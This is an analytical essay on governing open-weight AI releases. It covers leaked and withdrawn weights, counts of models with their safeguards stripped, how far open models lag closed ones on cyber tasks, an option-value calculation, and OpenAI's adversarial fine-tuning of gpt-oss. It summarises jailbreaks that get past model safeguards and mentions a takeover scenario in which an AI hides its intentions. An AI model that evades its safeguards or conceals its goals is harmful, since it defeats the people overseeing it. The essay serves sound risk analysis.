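Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for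 everybody. It announced the shutdown the same day, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* confirms.

The shutdown gave Anthropic time to fix the problem. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how one could be exploited. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access to both models the next day, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have trained the same classifier but could not have made anyone use it.

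Even this withdrawal was not fully reversible. It could not undo what customers had done with the models in the three days before the order. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old one. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, written for Fortune, that the order did lasting damage to customers' trust in American frontier models. The benefit may also have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government briefly removed an ability that people could get elsewhere.

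Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. The next day the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had downloaded the weights and put them back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One copy, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026.

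Microsoft also had little legal ground for demanding the copies back. According to a re-upload on Hugging Face, Microsoft had taken down the original files. The re-upload lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits redistribution. The hosting company OctoAI had also put the largest version on its servers just before Microsoft withdrew it.

Nothing suggests that WizardLM-2 did serious harm. The team had missed the test, not run it and found a problem, and the largest version was a fine-tuned copy of a model that anyone could already download. The case is strong evidence that a few hours online are enough to make copies permanent, but it is little help in judging how often that matters.

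Copies can become permanent even without a public release. Meta gave the LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and in 2023 somebody leaked them on the message board 4chan. A body that could not tolerate a public copy of Northmere's model should therefore not let even vetted researchers download it.

### How copies and altered versions spread

*The ATOM Report* (2026) records more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026. There were fewer users than downloads, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Most models hardly spread. In the data used in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of about 714,000 models accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. A new frontier model is likely to be among the few that spread widely.

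Versions without safeguards are common. The security firm 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, most of them made by people who had not removed the safeguards themselves. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, once a tool had automated the work.

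10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended these models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. An AI model did the classifying and nobody checked it against human judgement, so the totals are approximate. The totals are also counts of entries on a website, and several entries may contain the same weights.

An earlier and larger count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards and found that a third had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had published without any moderation. The count therefore includes both models that people altered and models that never had safeguards.

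Much of this activity involves small models. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Kimi K3 has hundreds of times as many parameters. The counts are good evidence that somebody will alter almost any popular model, but weaker evidence that many criminals can run an altered frontier model.

### When permanent copies matter less

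A model becomes less important as better ones appear. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a difficult test of long cyberattacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that closed models began solving parts of the test in early 2026 and that Kimi K3 later did too. An attacker choosing a free model today would have little reason to pick the best one from 2025.

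Ageing is not reliable protection, though. One family of altered models powered 30 per cent of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because it was easy to install. An old model also keeps its abilities. Network owners can fix the weaknesses it can exploit, but if it can help someone make a dangerous virus, that help remains useful until there is a vaccine or another defence.

Few people can run the largest models themselves, so hosting companies can restrict access to them. Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Moonshot could in principle use those agreements to require monitoring, or to make hosts stop serving a version that proved dangerous. But the requirement does not cover companies that use the model internally, and a criminal group would ignore it.

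Websites that distribute weights also have some influence. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data, so acting against them would affect more of the supply than pursuing over a thousand people who remove safeguards. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says further copies of those models remain available.

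The most serious limit is that another developer may publish a model with the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its closed Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits without human help. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a test by the nonprofit SaferAI supports its concern about weak safeguards. The previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the test's offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

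If the body refused to let Northmere publish an intrusion tool, it might therefore delay such tools by only a few months, unless it could also stop other developers from publishing them. The refusal would still be worthwhile if defenders could use those months.

### How long the delay might be

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), contains the most detailed public estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI ran the same tests on both, matched each open model with the closed models that performed most like it, and counted the months between their release dates.

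One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code. They ranged from tasks that needed some technical background to tasks that needed more than ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

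The other tests were simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. AISI describes one in detail, a company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The estimate of four to seven months comes mainly from one open model on two kinds of test. From its internal tests, AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

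AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. None had human defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so a real attack could be harder. But AISI did not tune the open models for best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

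Kimi K3, tested a few weeks after GLM-5.2, did better but remained well behind the most capable American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

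Later estimates vary with the model and the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. For general ability, Mozilla estimates an average lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, only slightly less than the 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The gap in general ability has therefore not shrunk steadily, and a body that assumed a fixed delay could be wrong by months in either direction.

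These figures all measure the lag from a closed model's release. The developer has the model before then and can share it with defenders first, which gives defenders more time than the published lag suggests.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic used its lead to run Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain or protect critical software. Fasano and colleagues report that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models of similar ability were widely available. That is a substantial benefit, but each vulnerability remains open to attack until the software's owner writes a fix and users install it.

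Publishing a fix can help an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes to its code before users receive the finished update. The model used those fixes to identify the vulnerabilities and build attacks on six recent releases. With $1,000 of computing power, it could produce an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who merely loaded a malicious page. Months of warning therefore help most if defenders also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

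Some preparations take only weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that when the government shut down Fable 5, an official told Axios the model had to stay locked until national security agencies had strengthened their defences, possibly within a few weeks. Z.ai's safety work on GLM-5.3 delayed the release of its weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to warn large software companies, but probably not enough for a hospital to replace old equipment.

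Suppose the body received Northmere's bad finding in October and expected a comparable open model four to seven months later. Defenders would have until some time between February and May. Northmere could immediately give software maintainers access to the model through its servers, starting with those who maintain programs that hospitals, banks and power companies share. The body could tell those organisations which updates to install first but could not give them the staff to install them, so smaller ones might still be exposed in May.

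A similar delay would help much less against a biological threat. AISI says its cyber results cannot support conclusions about other abilities, and the vaccine work Amodei describes would take years. If Northmere's model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a competitor's release seven months later would probably come long before the defence was ready.

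## How much waiting is worth, with a worked calculation

If Northmere's weights are refused release in October, they can still be released later, but publishing them can't be undone. Economists call the gain from keeping such a choice open its option value, and their formula also shows when waiting is worth nothing.

### Option value in economics

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea using a tract of land that its owner can either develop permanently now or preserve and reconsider later. Nobody knows today whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but everybody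 will know by the next period. An owner who develops now because the average outcome looks better gives up the chance to decide with that knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to a model's weights. Let B stand for the benefit of a choice and E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. The option value of waiting is then:

E[max(B<sub>open</sub>, B<sub>closed</sub>)] − max(E[B<sub>open</sub>], E[B<sub>closed</sub>])

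The part before the minus sign is the average result if the body learns what each model is like and makes the better choice for it. The part after it is the best average result the body can get if it has to make the same choice for every model. The difference can never be negative, because a body that knows the truth about a model can always ignore it and choose as it would have without it.

Economists who study investment use an equivalent formula. Fisher takes an example from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, in which a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building now may be profitable on average and still be a mistake, because a firm that waits can skip the factory if the price falls. Pindyck describes investing as "killing" the option to wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel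 ran simulations in which it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

The OECD says that this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A decision on open weights involves the first two. Whether the body learns anything depends on what it does between January and October. If it delays without testing the model, it gains nothing unless defences improve in the meantime.

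The landowner might also develop only part of the land. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions change in that case. Northmere can also take partial steps, such as selling access through its servers or publishing a smaller model, which bring some of the benefit while keeping the main choice open.

### Gradual adoption of a risky technology

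*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In the model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so industries should switch slowly at first and faster later.

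Their example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous and a 50 per cent chance that an industry using it cannot abandon it. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay barely reduces its large long-run gains.

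These time scales don't apply to open weights. The model describes industries adopting AI and assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. But the reason for caution is stronger for weights, because the body can be almost certain that published copies will survive. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, which is a good reason not to leave the October decision to Northmere.

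### Northmere's decision in numbers

Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula, so these figures are invented. The example covers many models like Northmere's and sets the value of selling access to each through its developer's servers at zero. Publishing the weights of a harmless model adds 10, because customers can run it themselves and researchers can study it, while publishing those of a dangerous model subtracts 100. Fifteen per cent of the models are dangerous, and nobody can tell which before training.

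If the body lets developers publish every model untested, the average result is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it withholds every model permanently, the result is 0. A free and perfect evaluation would let it publish all the harmless models and none of the dangerous ones, for an average of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. The best average without an evaluation is 0, so the option value is 8.5.

Real evaluations cost money and are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and costs 0.5 per model.

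| Model | Evaluators' finding | Share of all models | Decision | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Clean | 76.5% | Publish | +7.65 |
| Harmless | Flagged | 8.5% | Refuse | 0 |
| Dangerous | Flagged | 12% | Refuse | 0 |
| Dangerous | Clean | 3% | Publish | −3.00 |
| Cost of evaluation | | | | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | | **+4.15** |

Evaluating first is therefore worth 4.15, about half as much as a perfect test but clearly better than either alternative. The body refuses 20.5 per cent of models, and about 41 per cent of those are harmless. These wrongful refusals lose only 0.85 in benefits, while the dangerous models that pass cause 3 in harm. Catching 90 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80 would add 1.5 to the value of evaluating first, whereas halving the false alarms would add only about 0.4.

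### Where the answer changes

With the other figures fixed, evaluating first is the best policy if between about 2 and 29 per cent of models are dangerous. Below that range, the losses from evaluating outweigh the benefits, and the body should let developers publish without an evaluation. Above it, too many dangerous models pass the evaluation, and the body should withhold every model. Two people who agree on every other figure could therefore want opposite rules if one expects 1 per cent of frontier models to be dangerous and the other expects 40 per cent.

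The January review in two-stage approval is also valuable if it lowers the share of dangerous models. If it led to better filtering of the training data, and this cut the share from 15 to 10 per cent, evaluating first would be worth 5.6 instead of 4.15. The review would then be worthwhile if it cost less than the difference of 1.45 per model, which is almost three times the assumed cost of the evaluation.

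The size of the loss matters even more. For testing to beat a permanent ban, evaluators need to catch only a little over half of the dangerous models if a dangerous release loses 100, but over 95 per cent if it loses 1,000. With a loss of 1,000, an evaluation that caught 80 per cent, as in the table, would leave the body with an average loss of almost 23. So an evaluation that is good enough for software vulnerabilities may be far too weak for a model that could help start a pandemic.

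This calculation assumes that nobody overrides the body's refusals. Suppose instead that somebody overrides each refusal with probability q, and the developer publishes the model anyway. Most refused models are dangerous, so publishing all of them would lose 0.12 × 100 − 0.085 × 10 = 11.15. The value of evaluating first becomes 4.15 − 11.15q. If q exceeds about 37 per cent, this value is negative, and a permanent ban that everybody obeyed would be better.

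But a ban can also be broken. If this happens with the same probability q, and developers then publish untested models, the ban is worth −6.5q, and evaluating first is worth more until q reaches about 89 per cent. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show that a promise made in January is harder to break than a refusal made in October, whatever the true rate of overrides is.

### A promise that the body can lift

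Only a permanent commitment to withhold weights is the opposite of deferral, though people often discuss all withholding commitments that way. A commitment that the body lifts after a clean evaluation is deferral with closed weights as the default. It relies on the same test, so it is also worth 4.15. A permanent commitment is worth 0 because it gives up the option to publish a harmless model.

When a review is late, the default determines whether the model stays closed or its developer may publish it untested. Suppose evaluators miss the deadline for one model in ten. The average value falls to about 3.7 under the closed default and about 3.1 under the open one. If 39 per cent of reviews are late, the closed default is still worth about 2.5, while the open default is worth nothing.

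A promise could instead lapse on a fixed date. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests something similar if open models seem likely to catch up with closed ones. Governments would require a waiting period before the weights were released, so that people could build the model into their defences, perhaps through its developer's servers. If no one evaluates the model during that period, the body is only postponing an untested release. Postponement would then be better than a permanent ban only if the loss from a dangerous model fell from 100 to below about 57 by the publication date. A fall that large is more plausible for some software vulnerabilities than for a new virus.

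Everybody may want to break a permanent promise for good reasons. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has cause to replace it with a better one. They study a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator does and may care less about the harm. In this setting, the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee against the worst case is a limit on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

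A permanent promise fails that test once the evaluation comes back clean and the body trusts it, because the body would then do better by letting Northmere publish. A promise that states in January the conditions for lifting it doesn't have this problem. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology can grow in steps, whereas weights are either public or not, so their speed limit suits a gradual widening of access through Northmere's servers better than the final release of the weights for public download.

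A permanent decision not to release the weights has one advantage that the figures leave out. If no evaluation result can change that decision, nobody gains by pressuring the evaluators for a favorable one.

### What delay costs

The value of 4.15 also depends on a harmless model being as useful after the evaluation as before, but newer models will make it less useful. If the gain from publishing it fell from 10 to about 4.6 during the review, evaluating first would be no better than a permanent ban. If the model's benefits were spread evenly over one year, that would take about six and a half months. Northmere's evaluators take about one month, so the delay justifies setting them a deadline but hardly justifies skipping the test.

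Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, copy it by distillation or find a foreign substitute, while a small organisation trying to defend itself often can't. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and ordinary defenders need about 1.43, so restriction gives the attackers a head start.

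Commey compares four policies for a model that already exists and is known to be useful for both attack and defence. In the main example, the best policy gives selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publishes it with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, permanent control is third, and publication with minimal restrictions is last. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, giving defenders the model first in 31.3 per cent, and permanent control in 18.3 per cent.

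Those percentages are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32.3 per cent of cases when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in only 7.7 per cent with a narrower range. The size of the permanent loss from publication is also an assumption. The exercise is more useful for showing reviewers what to measure, especially how fast defenders can act. If defenders need two years on average to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start protects a typical defender only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure.

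*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a race to patch or exploit software vulnerabilities. Defenders start at a disadvantage because patching takes longer than attacking. Giving them a new model first helps, but giving it to both sides at once or withholding it from both does not remove the disadvantage. The best length of the head start depends on what the developer loses by waiting. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the paper uses panels of language models to estimate how much each new model would help either side.

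These findings affect the loss of 100 assumed for Northmere. If attackers would soon have an equivalent model anyway, publication adds less harm and may help defenders more. Once the loss falls below about 11, publishing without an evaluation is better than evaluating first, but the body can hardly judge in January whether the loss is that low.

Developers may also decline to fund a model that they might not be allowed to open. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to study why companies open their models, and their preliminary estimates put the immediate benefits at less than half of the immediate costs. Companies open their models anyway because what outsiders build with one model helps the company improve its next one, which attracts more users. A rule that makes future releases uncertain therefore threatens the later benefits that justify openness.

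This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against evaluation. With the figures above, a developer starting a new model has a 79.5 per cent chance of being able to publish it, and one that makes it harmless has a 90 per cent chance, while a permanent ban would reduce both chances to zero. The value of 0 for closed service also assumes that the developer would train the model under any rule. If Northmere cancelled the project, its customers would lose the hosted service as well as the download, and a permanent ban would be worth less than 0.

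### Evidence that appears only after release

Another objection is that evaluators cannot discover everything in advance, so a body may wait for evidence that only release can provide. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA's inquiry that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It published the full GPT-2 only after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions.

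A developer can gather some of this evidence by offering access through its own servers, without giving up the option. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, studied their activity and cut them off, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running the weights themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a separate choice from a small launch, because the benefit of a pilot is learning instead of revenue. Northmere could run its hosted service in the autumn partly as a pilot for the download.

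A pilot of this kind gives little evidence of what people would make of the model after months of unrestricted fine-tuning, because customers of the hosted service cannot do everything to it that a downloader could. Bengio and colleagues note that open release lets more people study a model, evaluate it and look for vulnerabilities. Some of them will find problems that Northmere's evaluators missed.

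They may well find them too late for that model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes any advance commitment to publish weights regardless of risk, partly because models can improve after their safety tests. Lessons from a published model mainly help the body decide about the next one. Evaluating first keeps most of that knowledge, since the body would still let developers publish about four models in five. Outsiders could study those and any smaller versions of the refused ones.

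### Waiting for a first, smaller harm

The blogger Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) argued for waiting much longer in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He doubts that open weights can last, but he does not want safety campaigners to use up their influence fighting them now. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but readily overreact once one has started, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

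A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, in Alexander's view, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but reaches the same conclusion. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and ban everything.

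He also thinks that supporters of open weights have a point about keeping people independent of a few large companies and that they deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

Under this approach, developers publish untested models until something goes wrong. With the invented figures, that beats evaluating first only if releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of less than about 11, roughly the gain from releasing a harmless one. The warning would also have some value because it would change later decisions, so the true limit is somewhat higher. The argument still holds only if the first serious harm is far smaller than 100.

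Hacking could give an early warning. Attacks happen every day, so criminals would probably use a slightly better model almost at once, and people would notice the damage while it was still limited. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare that the warning might never come. Suppose that AI-assisted attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and that models take six months to get from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by 1,000. The chance of no attempt in those six months is about 78 per cent. Alexander calls this the strongest counterargument. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

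The first successful attack might also be the catastrophe. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, so in most years nothing would happen, but in a very bad one millions would die. We can therefore learn almost nothing about this risk from the median attack on Wikipedia's list. Greenblatt adds that a widely reported attack could inspire imitators, so even a small first harm might make others more likely before any ban took effect.

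Greenblatt nevertheless agrees with Alexander that people worried mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against these releases. He thinks open weights help outside researchers work on safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that these benefits may prevent more deaths than the releases cause. His conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of a roughly 30 per cent chance of AI takeover. He says the benefit would be substantially smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He also expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research by perhaps half, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

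A ban after the first foreshock would also leave every model already published in circulation. This would be tolerable if the most dangerous of them could only double the effect of an attack. But stronger models could come out before the ban, since investigators might need months to establish that an attacker had used an open model when no developer had a record of the requests. Alexander takes some comfort from a gap of about six months between closed and open models, but Raschka's estimate for December is about half that.

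Alexander's argument is also about how campaigners should spend limited influence, and if an international body had the power to approve training runs, most of that political fight would already be won. The body would need only money and a few weeks to evaluate a model before release. It would not have to ban open weights, and the supporters Alexander wants to give a chance could still publish every model that passed.

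## What evaluation of the trained model shows and what it misses

An evaluation is worth the cost and delay only if it gives the body information about Northmere's model that nobody could have forecast in January.

### How far a forecast gets

Developers can already forecast one property of a finished model very accurately. This is its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. They train a series of small models, record how the loss falls as the number of operations grows, and extend the curve. A common form of this "scaling law" is:

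L = L<sub>0</sub> + aC<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is the number of operations, L<sub>0</sub> is the loss that would remain however large the run, and a and b are constants fitted to the small runs. If b is 0.05, using ten times as many operations removes about 11 per cent of the loss above L<sub>0</sub>. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

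The body needs to know whether the model can break into a network, which is hard to judge from the loss. OpenAI also predicted fairly well how GPT-4 would do on most of a set of programming problems. But on a test that asks whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a prediction based on it would have been wrong.

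Long tasks are especially hard to forecast, because a small error in the predicted success rate at each step can become a large error over the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the simulated one that AISI uses, and a model has to get every step right. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 97 per cent per step it will complete 38 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent.

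Forecasts for the whole industry have been more accurate. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates to extrapolate general ability. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known coding test. CAISI measured 79 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and noted that its own scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. That is a good forecast, but it is about the best models in the world. The body could have used it to estimate roughly what somebody would be able to build by the end of the year, but not whether Northmere would build it.

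Post-training also makes forecasts based on computing power less reliable, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to post-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The score on Z.ai's own coding test rose by 50 per cent. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

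A reviewer can also be misled by the list of training data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two did about equally well (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Halving some datasets is much milder than filtering out everything hazardous, so this is weak evidence against strict filtering. But it shows that even the developer can misjudge how a change in the data will affect a particular skill.

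### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in spring 2025 that it would release an open-weight model, before it had finished testing one. It delayed the release for safety tests and published gpt-oss that August, along with Wallace and colleagues' study of how dangerous other people could make the model.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the published version, which a determined attacker will alter. OpenAI therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. The company did not publish the altered copies. It left out a third danger it tracks,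 AI that improves itself, because it thought gpt-oss was nowhere near the level of concern.

The study compared the altered copies with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

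OpenAI ran four in-house biology tests. One requires long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, and experts score about 20 per cent on it. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the experts. The altered copy did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how and lower on the other three tests.

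The altered copy was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. But on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the harmful training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered copy scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

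The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the model's scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

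OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. It says this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

Evaluators have to test an open model in altered form because users can train away the refusals that produced the zero on the attack questions. If OpenAI had planned to keep gpt-oss on its own servers, those refusals would have been real protection, because customers could not have removed them without the company's involvement. For a model that anyone can download, the altered version's score, which beat the experts, is more relevant.

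The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do, because OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training. But a patient attacker might do better than OpenAI did, since its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try to teach the model the hazardous material it had filtered out earlier. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and no outside body could overrule it.

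### When the comparison moves

Marginal risk gave OpenAI a practical standard because the company could compare test scores instead of trying to predict how many people might be harmed. But the models in the comparison change quickly. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the testing had finished. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call the approach a "moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A body reviewing Northmere's model would have to update its list of comparison models on the day it decided.

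Each published model also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the body approves any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 3 percentage points over the best model already online. Ten releases could then raise that chance from 5 to 35 per cent, and the body would have approved them all. Wallace and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend also considering absolute risk, which is how dangerous the model is regardless of what else is available.

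The body could therefore set a ceiling that no open-weight model may exceed, however small its advance over models already available. If a developer outside the agreement has already published a model above the ceiling, refusing Northmere protects nobody from that model, and Northmere will say so. The body would still have a reason to refuse if doing so kept the baseline from rising further, but that reason becomes less convincing with every rival that ignores the ceiling.

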